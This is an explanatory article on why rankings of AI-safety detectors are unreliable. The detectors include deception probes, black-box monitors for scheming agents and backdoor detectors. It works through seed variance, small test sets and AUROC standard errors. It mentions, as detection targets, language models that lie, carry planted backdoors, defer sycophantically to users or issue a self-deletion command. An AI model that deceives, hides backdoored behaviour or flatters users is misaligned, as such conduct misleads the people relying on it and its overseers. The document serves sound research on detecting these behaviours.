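# How random seeds and small benchmarks make rankings of AI detection methods unreliable

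## Detectors, benchmark boards and what a ranking claims

In AI safety, a detector is a method that scores how likely an input, output, activity record or model is to have an unwanted property, such as being a lie or hallucination, containing a backdoor planted during training, or coming from an agent that an attacker has taken over. Researchers who propose a detector usually compare it with others on a benchmark and rank them by average score. Many of these comparisons use only a handful of tasks and one to five training runs per detector. With so few, a new random seed, a different task or more tuning of one detector can reverse the order. To interpret such a ranking, a reader needs to know what the scores mean and what conclusion "A beats B" can support.

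### Three detectors

At each layer, a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it handles. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations. It learns the weights from examples, so that the sum is, for instance, high for lies and low for honest answers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) calls linear probes the dominant approach to detecting deception, and the blog glossary *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls them "the dumbest possible technique". To train a probe, Kumar asked models in Google's Gemma 3 family 1,000 factual questions under two sets of standing instructions, one asking for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. The probe learned to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at the end of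 each answer.

A detector can also be a language model with a prompt, like the monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). Each monitor reads the record of an AI agent's work (the user's requests, the agent's calls to software tools and the results), but not the agent's private reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The same record can get a different score on a second reading because the monitor's output is generated partly at random. In the paper's experiments, this variation was small compared with the noise caused by which records happened to be in the dataset.

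The third example is a detector for backdoors, which are behaviors that someone hides in a model and that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program on backdoors called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one detector from the program that never runs the suspect model. It computes summary statistics of the model's weights, such as averages, norms and eigenvalues, and passes them to an ordinary classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned.

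### Items, boards and runs

An item is one labelled example that a detector scores. Items with the unwanted property are positives, and the rest are negatives. An item is one answer for Kumar's probe and a whole neural network for the TrojAI detector, so adding an item for the TrojAI detector requires training another network. A task is a set of items built to test detection of one thing in one setting. The monitored model is the AI model whose behavior or internal state the detector examines.

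A benchmark board, or board, is a results table that ranks detectors on fixed tasks and monitored models, with a fixed metric and rules. NIST, the US standards agency, hosted a public one for TrojAI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as rulers "in both senses of the word", since people measure with them and the results influence the direction of the whole field.

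A benchmark board's results depend on which datasets are chosen for it. *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, uses 24 of the 113 datasets in a public collection, with each of the 24 chosen to cover a different kind of concept. That is a sensible way to get variety, but the average over those 24 may differ from the average over the whole collection.

Most trained detectors depend on random choices of which examples go into the training set, the order in which the classifier sees them, and sometimes its starting weights. A seed is the number that starts the random generator and so fixes all these choices. A run is one complete training and scoring of a detector under one seed. Two runs of the same method with different seeds produce two trained copies that may disagree about the same item. People use "the probe" to mean both the method and a trained copy, which causes a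 good deal of confusion about rankings.

### From scores to error rates

Suppose a detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented).

AUROC, which some papers write as AUC or ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Suppose a detector scores two lies, the positives, at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first lie scores above all three honest answers and the second scores above two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the honest answer at 0.6 had scored 0.4 instead, it would tie with the second lie, and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a detector well below 0.5 tends to score negatives above positives.

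AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI made it the main metric partly to measure how well a detector separates clean models from poisoned ones without penalizing badly calibrated probabilities.

In use, a detector also needs a threshold, the score at or above which it raises an alert. With the threshold at 0.5, the invented detector flags one lie and one honest answer. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of positives it flags, is 1/2. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives it flags, is 1/3. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it flag both lies and still only one honest answer, so precision rises to 2/3 while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

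Unlike TPR and FPR, precision depends on how common positives are. If *p* is the share of positives among all items, then

precision = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Another invented detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. On a benchmark where half the items are positive, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 95 percent. With the same TPR and FPR, on a million records of which one in a thousand is positive, it raises 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones, so its precision is 1.8 percent.

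*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* objects to plain AUROC because it covers every false-positive rate, including rates that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check. Two detectors with equal AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates, so changing only the metric may change which one ranks first.

### Standard errors and intervals

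Any figure on a board is an estimate, and repeating the study would probably give a slightly different one. The standard deviation measures how far single results typically lie from their average. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across many repeats of the study. For an average of *n* independent results, the usual formula is the standard deviation of those results divided by √*n*. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, most often 95 percent, would contain the true average.

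In an invented example, five runs of one detector give AUROCs of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. The average is 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the standard error is 0.032/√5, or 0.014. With only five results, the 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of results. The interval therefore runs from 0.80 to 0.88.

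"Repeated" can mean different things. In this example, it means training again with a new seed while keeping the items, the task and the monitored model the same. Another researcher might keep one trained copy and draw new items. Both can report a standard error as a ± after the average, but the first measures variation across seeds and the second measures variation across items. A board that prints error bars without stating what varied omits the information readers most need to interpret them.

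### A board with nine tasks

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published a benchmark board about chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A capable language model that reads this text is already a strong detector, so they looked for tasks on which reading falls short. The board has nine tasks and eight methods. Three methods are probes: a linear probe, an attention probe that pools activations from the whole text, and a probe that first translates the activations into a larger set of features. The fourth, TF-IDF, is a classifier that uses word frequencies. The other four use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a reader, with or without a few labelled examples, and answering with yes or no or with a score from 0 to 100.

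The eight methods meet on seven of the nine tasks:

| Task | What the detector must tell | Out-of-distribution test items |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning termination | Will the model stop thinking within 100 tokens? | 58 |
| Self-deletion | Will Gemma issue a command to delete itself in its next reply? | 100 |
| Follow-up response | Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model reports? | 88 |
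| User preference | Did the model agree only because the user had stated a view? | 4,633, from 98 comments |
| Professor's hint | Did the model defer to an answer from a "Stanford professor"? | 1,196, from 20 questions |
| Atypical answer | Is this a minority answer for this model? | 660, from 22 questions |
| Atypical length | Is this reasoning longer or shorter than the model's average on the prompt? | 200, from 58 prompts |

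The eighth task is to estimate how undecided the model is partway through its reasoning, and it has its own metric. The ninth, choosing which sentences to keep when shortening a reasoning text, is used to compare five other methods. The board that ranks all eight methods is therefore a grid of seven tasks by eight methods.

"Out of distribution" means that the test data differ in kind from the training data. Ivanova and colleagues test on a new domain for five of the tasks. For the first two, they keep the same test set and change the training data instead. Their main metric is the true-positive rate (TPR) multiplied by the true-negative rate (1 − FPR), so coin-flipping would score 0.25. They choose each probe's threshold on separate validation data and keep it fixed for testing.

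On average, the probes and TF-IDF outperform the GPT-5.2 readers out of distribution. The error bars show one standard error over the seven tasks, and Ivanova and colleagues caution that seven is a small sample. Results also vary widely between tasks, and no method leads on all of them. On reasoning termination, every probe has an out-of-distribution AUROC above 0.90, while the readers do worse than chance. On atypical length, the attention probe is the only trained method that keeps up with the readers.

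The list of tasks also changed between versions. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* presents five tasks, including one on how undecided the model is, which the nine-task board leaves out of its main average. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* has nine tasks and adds human reviewers and an AI agent with tools for inspecting the model. Again, different kinds of method win on different tasks. The average that decides first place therefore depends on a list that was still changing, though nobody did anything improper.

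### Four meanings of "A beats B"

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that people often use benchmarks to justify claims that go far beyond the tasks the benchmarks' makers had in mind. For detectors, "A beats B" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that tests one of them may not test the others.

| What "A beats B" asserts | What the experiment must vary |
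|---|---|
| This trained copy of A outscores this trained copy of B on these items | Nothing, or the items if the claim extends to more of the same sort |
| Method A outscores method B on these tasks, averaged over runs | The seeds, with complete retraining |
| Method A outscores method B on new tasks of the same kind | The tasks, and the monitored models if the claim covers other models |
| Method A outscores method B on another board | The boards |

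The claim about trained copies is the easiest to settle. Taken literally, it requires only comparing the two copies' AUROCs on the test items. Usually people also mean the claim to cover further items of the same sort, which requires a confidence interval over items. An engineer about to deploy that copy on data much like the test data may not need anything more.

Anyone who recommends one detection method over another has to put both through several complete training runs and judge them by the average difference, because readers will train their own copies. In a single run of each, the worse method can score higher by chance, and changing the random seed sometimes reverses the ranking.

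Extra seeds and extra items do not help much to predict how well a detector will do on new tasks, because the sample size is then the number of tasks. Reese and colleagues report that the weight-statistics detector from TrojAI had an AUROC of 0.99 in each of the first two rounds on malware-detection models, but 0.72 in the third. Rerunning the first two rounds would not have revealed this drop, however many times it was done.

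The phrase "of the same kind" also needs care, because Ivanova and colleagues prioritized tasks where reading the chain of thought falls short. Probes' lead over readers on those tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks where reading works. They decline to call probes better in general, and they point out that trained methods had far more labelled examples to learn from.

Benchmark boards differ in how their makers produced the positives, which models they monitored and often which metric they used, so a lead that looks secure on one board may not hold on another. A test of the fourth claim has to score both detectors on boards that were not used to build or choose either one, and each such board supplies one observation.

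Kumar's results show that a test can establish the first claim precisely and leave the fourth unknown. On the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the held-out part of its own dataset, with a 95 percent interval of 0.999 to 1.0 from 10,000 random resamples of the data. The same probe scored 0.460 on a dataset of deception in role-play. It scored 0.147 on a dataset where the model's answers contradict its own estimated beliefs, so honest answers outscored deceptive ones in about 85 percent of pairs. The interval is correct, but it only describes how the probe would do on other items from the same source. Even a hundred times as many of those items would not have shown how it does on other kinds of deception.

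The ranking of two probes can change with the dataset, just as a single probe's score can. On the first dataset, the probe trained on it scores 1.00 and a probe trained on role-play scores 0.774. On the belief data, which neither probe was trained on, the role-play probe leads by 0.222 to 0.147, but both scores are worse than chance, so the lead is meaningless.

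## Random seeds and how few runs reverse an order

The worse of two detection methods can score higher by chance. How often this happens depends on the true gap between their average scores, how much each method's score varies from run to run, and how many runs each method gets.

### What a seed controls

In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained nine kinds of text classifier with 100 seeds each and listed what the seed affects. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, the seed sets some of the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training (dropout). In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the seed selects the examples and features used to build each tree.

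In detector research, a seed may also determine the split between training and test data, or the words a prompted language model samples when it writes its verdict.

Two papers that both report five seeds may have varied different things. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Each training step used the whole dataset, so there was no data order to vary, and the seed mainly set the starting weights. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) used each new seed to retrain the image classifier that the backdoor detector examines. So only Tamang's spread across seeds includes differences between the monitored models.

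### What still varies when the seed is fixed

Runs with the same seed can still produce different numbers, because computers round after each addition and so the result depends on the order of the additions. On a computer that kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would then be 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors often change the order of their additions with the batch size, the number of inputs they handle together. A server can therefore compute slightly different activations for the same text when it is busy.

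*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how changing the batch size and number format affects probes on three open models. Khatri trained each of 768 probes to classify film reviews or spam messages under one batch size and number format, then tested it under others. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

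The effect is larger when a probe reads text that the model is generating. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words) the model picks, and the two runs then continue with different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size made the text diverge by the twentieth token for a quarter of the inputs. Verdicts changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.12 to 0.15 percent of cases where it had not. The changes went about equally in both directions, so most of them did not show up in overall accuracy.

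Numerical noise can also enter during training. When Khatri retrained all the probes from the same stored activations with the same seed, every accuracy was identical. But Khatri cites earlier studies of large networks in which differences in low-level computation during training caused about as much variation as a new seed. For a small probe that reads a fixed prompt, rounding is too small to explain a gap of even one percentage point.

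### Detectors with no training randomness

Some detectors are trained without any random choices. Yuan and Zobel point out that training a logistic regression or a support vector machine, two standard classifiers, is deterministic once the training set is fixed. Fitting a linear probe this way with ten seeds gives ten identical probes and a standard deviation of zero. But logistic regression can also depend on the seed. Khatri fitted logistic regressions in small batches and stopped when the validation error stopped improving, and with that procedure a different seed can produce a different probe.

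A standard deviation of zero across seeds is correct, but it shows only that changing the seed did not change the result. The training examples are a sample, and another sample of the same size would give the probe different weights. To measure that variation, a researcher has to draw a new training set and refit the probe for each run. Changing the seed also does not measure variation across test items and tasks.

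Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested methods for predicting when a language model's answer is wrong. One method, maximum sequence probability, uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is 1 for a perfect ordering of answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, maximum sequence probability had an average PRR of 0.57 over three datasets with short answers and −0.01 over three with long answers. Because the method needs no training, neither score would vary across training seeds.

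Activation clustering looks for poisoned training images by splitting each class into two groups according to the network's activations. Tamang reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found 96 percent of the poisoned images when 5 percent of the dataset was poisoned. At 10 percent, it found none with any of the five seeds. The method ignores the smaller group if it makes up more than 35 percent of a class, and at the higher rate half of the attacked class was poisoned. Tamang offers this as a likely explanation but did not inspect the groups. The standard deviation at 10 percent was 0.000, but this agreement between seeds does not show how the detector performs at 5 percent, where it usually works.

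### The chance of a reversal

Suppose that method A's true average is higher than method B's by *d*, that the scores of single runs have standard deviation *s* for both methods, and that each method gets *n* independent runs. The average of *n* runs has variance *s*²/*n*. When two independent averages are subtracted, their variances add, so the observed gap has variance 2*s*²/*n* and standard deviation *s*√(2/*n*). The observed gap is centered on *d*, and the order reverses when it falls below zero. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, then

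P(reversal) = Φ(−*d* / (*s*√(2/*n*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

The second column of the table applies the formula to an invented example in which A's true average AUROC is 0.01 higher than B's and the standard deviation across runs is 0.02. The other two columns show how well a researcher can estimate the average and the spread from the same runs, and they hold for any normally distributed scores.

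| Runs per method | Chance that B comes out ahead | 95% interval for a method's average, in sample standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the sample value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 27% | ±2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 21% | ±1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 13% | ±0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 3% | ±0.4 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

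Even with five runs, a respectable number in this literature, the worse method ranks first about one time in five. Extra runs help slowly because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Getting the order right is also easier than showing that the gap is real. A common standard is 80 percent power in a two-sided 5 percent test, which means that the test would detect a true gap of this size in four studies out of five. The number of runs needed for each method is approximately

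*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

In the example, this gives about 63 runs per method. Few papers on detectors use nearly that many, although the runs would often take little compute for a linear probe on stored activations.

For a given number of runs, the chance of a wrong order depends only on the ratio of the true gap to the spread across seeds. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.01, a single run of each method would give the wrong order only 4 percent of the time. Yuan and Zobel found a much larger spread. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, had a standard deviation above 0.075 across seeds in 9 of 11 combinations of transformer and task. They note that researchers have presented differences of less than 0.02 as improvements. With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.075, the worse method would win 34 percent of comparisons with five runs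 per method, and the power calculation gives about 220 runs per method. Their tasks were sentiment analysis, fake news and yes-or-no questions, so the figures may not carry over to probes. The traditional classifiers in the same study were stable across seeds.

When the two methods have different spreads or different numbers of runs, √(*s*<sub>A</sub>²/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>²/*n*<sub>B</sub>) replaces *s*√(2/*n*). A deterministic detector adds zero to this sum, but the other method still adds noise. If B were deterministic in the invented example, a single run of A would fall below it 31 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the 36 percent when both methods vary.

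The formula assumes independent runs. If A and B share a random data split in each run, their scores will tend to rise and fall together, and reversals will usually be rarer than the formula implies. The formula also covers only reversals caused by what the seed changes, with the items and tasks held fixed.

### What three runs reveal about the spread

The formula requires *s*, which is hard to estimate accurately from only three runs. Suppose three runs of a detector give AUROCs of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 (invented numbers). The average is 0.84 and the sample standard deviation is 0.02. With three results, the 95 percent interval for the average extends 4.30 standard errors on either side, which is 4.30/√3, or about 2.5, sample standard deviations. The interval is therefore 0.79 to 0.89.

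The spread is even less certain, with a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation of about 0.01 to 0.13. If a rival's true average is 0.01 lower and its spread is the same, the chance that three runs of each method put the rival ahead is 12 percent at the low end of that interval and 46 percent at the high end. Using the sample value of 0.02 gives 27 percent, which a researcher may mistake for a measurement.

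These calculations also assume that scores follow a bell curve, but they don't when training occasionally goes badly wrong. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) tested detectors that read a neural network's weights and predict whether it contains a backdoor. One test used BadNets, an attack that stamps a white patch on some training images. In that test, one of their own detectors, which summarizes the weights layer by layer before making a prediction, had an average AUROC of 0.896 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.122.

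Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, those two figures nearly determine the three results. One run must have scored around 0.75 and the other two above 0.92. The usual 95 percent interval for the average would run from 0.59 to 1.20, and its impossible upper end is a sign that a bell curve fits these scores poorly.

Two simpler detectors scored higher on average and varied much less between runs. One that works on individual weights without the layer summaries scored 0.977 ± 0.007, and one that uses basic statistics of each layer scored 0.986 ± 0.002. These results don't show that the layered design is worse in a typical run. Its average is about 0.08 below that of the detector without layer summaries, but the standard error of this gap is about 0.07. The layered design may usually work and sometimes fail in training. One bad run out of three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from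 1 to 91 percent, so more runs would be needed to establish how often it fails.

In another comparison from the same experiment, three seeds are enough to rank the two detectors. Against an attack with a fainter patch, the detector without layer summaries scored 0.454 ± 0.029 and the one based on layer statistics scored 0.999 ± 0.001, a gap too large for any plausible variation between seeds to reverse.

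The metric also affects how much seeds seem to matter. Against an attack that slightly warps the image, the detector without layer summaries had an AUROC of 0.553 ± 0.053 but an accuracy of 0.503 ± 0.368. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the scores fall relative to the threshold, which can shift a lot between trained copies.

In Tamang's results on clean data, the average is not close to the result of any single run. With no poisoned images in CIFAR-10, activation clustering wrongly flagged 3.46 percent of the images with one seed, 3.00 percent with another and none with the other three, for an average of 1.3 percent. If two in five is the true frequency of bad runs, a study with one seed would have had a 60 percent chance of reporting a perfect result, and a study with three seeds would have had a 22 percent chance. The cause is unknown, but Tamang suggests that some of the retrained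 classifiers may happen to form groups within a class that have nothing to do with poisoning. When results vary like this, a list of the individual results is much more useful than a mean and a standard deviation.

### How much seeds have mattered in practice

The best evidence that seeds can be a minor issue comes from Kramár and colleagues, who trained 100 copies of each probe architecture. They scored probes by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. For each architecture, they compared the test error of the copy with the lowest validation error to that of the copy with the median validation error. Picking the best copy instead of the median one reduced test error by a median of 0.003 across architectures. Switching from a plain linear probe to the best architecture reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025, a gain more than 13 times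 as large.

The figure of 13 compares the choice of architecture with the benefit of selecting a seed on validation data, which is smaller than the spread between seeds. The copy that looked best on validation data often did much worse on the test data than the best copy did. The average benefit was 0.008, which is larger than the median, and using it would make the ratio about 5. Architecture still matters more, and Kramár and colleagues reasonably advise working on it before tuning seeds.

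Even 100 seeds were too few to establish the order of the top probes in Kramár and colleagues' ranking. They repeatedly resampled their runs, picked the best copy of each architecture by validation error and compared the test errors. The probe they chose for further experiments beat the plain linear probe every time, but it beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated search system, only 51 percent of the time and a close variant of itself 48 percent of the time. The variant had the lower error in the main results, 2.50 percent against 2.64, but they did not choose it because its error bars were far wider. That seems a sensible reason for someone deploying a probe to prefer the one in second place.

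Seeds matter more when the test data differ from the training data. Stacey and colleagues trained one probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and another on the top layer, using five seeds for each, and tested both on a dataset of science questions. The table shows the PRR from the single seed used in their main results, followed by the five-seed average and standard deviation.

| Training data | Middle layer, one seed | Middle layer, five seeds | Top layer, one seed | Top layer, five seeds |
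|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| A mix of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.57 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.33 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

The spread grows with the shift for both probes, probably because many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and training doesn't force the copies to give the same results on unfamiliar data. In the bottom row, the middle layer is ahead by 0.68 with the single seed, more than twice the gap of 0.31 between the five-seed averages.

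With one run of each probe, the formula gives a 12 percent chance that the order reverses when the probes train on the same dataset and a 7 percent chance when they train on a different task. The chance is lower in the second case despite the wider spread because the gap between the probes also grew. Both figures are rough because they come from five seeds.

Averaging over three datasets cut the middle-layer probe's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05 in the different-task setting, and Stacey and colleagues take this as support for their single-seed results. It is good support for their main finding, that probes get much worse as the data shift, but not for their ranking of closely matched methods. In the same setting on Llama, six of the methods in their short-answer comparison score between 0.20 and 0.24. If their standard deviations are also about 0.05, two methods with a true gap of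 0.04 would come out in the wrong order 29 percent of the time, so the order of those six is close to arbitrary.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about seeds in *SIFT*, which studies detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They changed the reasoning in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating it, and recorded how often the verdict changed anyway. They also trained each detector with four seeds and measured how often the copies disagreed about unaltered text. They then subtracted this disagreement from the total rate of changed verdicts to try to isolate the changes caused by altering the text.

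For a detector based on the stability of the model's attention, the verdict changed in 28.2 percent of cases. The paper attributes 23.2 of those percentage points, or 82 percent of the changes, to seeds. It also states that seeds cause over 80 percent of the instability in all its detectors, but its own results contradict this. The share is 27 percent for SIFT, the detector that the paper introduces, and 30 percent for each of the other four. It would also be strange for four detectors to have exactly the same share if each was measured separately.

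The subtraction is also questionable. A single trained copy with no sampling always gives the same verdict on the same text. *SIFT* defines its measure as the same detector applied to both the original and the paraphrase, and if one copy is used on both, a difference between its verdicts cannot come from the seed. *SIFT* is therefore decent evidence that copies of a detector can disagree often, but poor evidence that seeds matter more than shifts in the data. Its advice to average the scores of three or four copies is still sound, because averaging reduces disagreement between copies whatever its share of the total.

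The problem predates probes on language models. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski studied detectors that flag inputs unlike a network's training data. Retraining the network with a new seed or data split barely affected its ordinary accuracy but could change the detectors' ranking.

Seeds can usually be ignored when the gap between methods is several times the standard deviation across runs and no run fails outright. They mattered little in a comparison of anomaly detectors on 690 datasets. But they can decide the order when the leading methods are nearly tied, when training sometimes fails, or when the test data are unlike the training data. In an audit of graph anomaly detectors, the top three changed from seed to seed. A researcher who does not know which situation applies can first run the two leading methods with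 five or ten seeds each, look at every result, and use the spread to decide how many more runs are needed.

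## Uncertainty from a small set of test items

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise from random seeds, but every run usually scores the same test items. With 100 items, averaging a thousand runs gives a very precise estimate of a detection method's performance on those 100. Its performance on another 100 items of the same kind can still be noticeably different, because each test set has a different mix of easy and hard items.

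Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a language model's test score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. For a single answer to a random question,

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance is the variance, across questions, of the model's average score on each question. The prediction variance is the variance in score between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. Averaging *K* answers per question divides the prediction variance by *K* but leaves the data variance unchanged. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model always repeats its own answer to a given question. The prediction variance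 is therefore zero, but each model's number of correct answers would still have a standard deviation of 5 across different samples of 100 questions, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence that B is better.

A monitor that samples its verdict has prediction noise. A trained probe gives the same item the same score every time (apart from rounding), so only data noise remains after training. Retraining the probe adds another kind of variation, which a larger test set does not average out because a bad training run tends to lower the scores on many items at once.

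Treating repeated tests on the same data as new data can make a comparison less reliable. In ten-part cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into ten parts and, for each part, train a model on the other nine and test it on that part. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between pairs of models with equal expected performance, where a valid statistical test should report a difference 5 percent of the time. The most common tests reported one 19 percent of the time after a single round of ten-part cross-validation and 77 percent of the time after 30 rounds on the same data. Any finite dataset slightly favors one of two equal models by chance, and a test that counts each round as new evidence will eventually report that chance difference as significant.

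### The standard error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC when the detector is fixed and the items vary. Let θ be the AUROC, *n*₊ the number of positives and *n*₋ the number of negatives. Then

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (*n*₊ − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / (*n*₊*n*₋) }

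*Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The formula includes them because the pairs used to compute an AUROC share items. For example, fifty lies and fifty honest answers make 2,500 pairs, but one lie with an unusually low score can fall below the honest answer in all 50 of its pairs.

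A researcher with the raw scores can calculate *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ directly. A reader who has only the published AUROC can use the approximations *Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). These approximations are based on exponential score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible distributions gave nearly the same standard error.

Take an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 positives and 50 negatives:

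- *Q*₁ = 0.90/1.10 = 0.8182, and *Q*₂ = 1.62/1.90 = 0.8526
- θ(1 − θ) = 0.09
- 49 × (0.8182 − 0.81) = 0.401
- 49 × (0.8526 − 0.81) = 2.089
- SE = √(2.580/2,500) = 0.032

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.90 ± 0.06. If the 2,500 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.006 instead of about 0.03.

With 200 items of each class, the standard error falls to 0.016, and an interval of ±0.01 takes about 2,000 of each. Negatives are often much easier to collect than positives, but with 5,000 negatives and only 50 positives, the standard error is still 0.029. The improvement from adding negatives depends on the assumed shape of the score distributions, but under any shape, having only 50 positives limits how far the standard error can fall.

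Hanley and McNeil give a similar example, in which a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The area under the ROC curve was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. They warned that the estimates are skewed when the true area is near 1, with the longer tail toward 0.5. Fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings raised the area to 0.905. The symmetric confidence interval around that value was 0.845 to 0.965, while an exact method gave 0.824 to 0.951.

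A simple way to get an asymmetric interval for an AUROC, θ, is to calculate the interval for log(θ/(1 − θ)) and convert its ends back. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* (2026), a meta-analysis, uses that scale to pool AUROCs. In the example with 50 items of each class, the converted interval is 0.82 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for the symmetric one. Neither method works for a perfect score, because at θ = 1 the standard error formula gives zero for any number of items.

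### Two detectors on the same items

Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC with a standard error of 0.032. If researchers test them on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap between the two AUROCs is 0.032 × √2, or 0.045. The gap then has to exceed 0.089 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and most published gaps are smaller.

Both detectors usually score the same items, so their errors are correlated. For example, a test set with several very obvious lies raises both AUROCs but barely changes the gap between them. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two AUROCs' variances minus twice their covariance, so positive correlation reduces it.

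*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) provided the standard method for this case. The method gives each item a value equal to the share of opposite-class items that the detector orders correctly against it. Averaging these values over either the positives or the negatives gives the AUROC. The table shows the values for an invented test with four lies and four honest answers.

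| Item | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lie 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lie 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lie 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Honest answer 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Honest answer 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Honest answer 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Honest answer 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A's AUROC is 0.875 and B's is 0.8125. To get the variance of an AUROC, DeLong's method takes the variance of the values among the lies divided by the number of lies, and adds the same quantity for the honest answers. That gives standard errors of 0.144 for A and 0.169 for B. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.0625 would have a standard error of √(0.144² + 0.169²), or 0.222. Applying the same calculation to the last column gives 0.088. The two detectors struggle with the same items and disagree about only one pair, so most of the error cancels. (Eight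 items are still far too few for a real test.)

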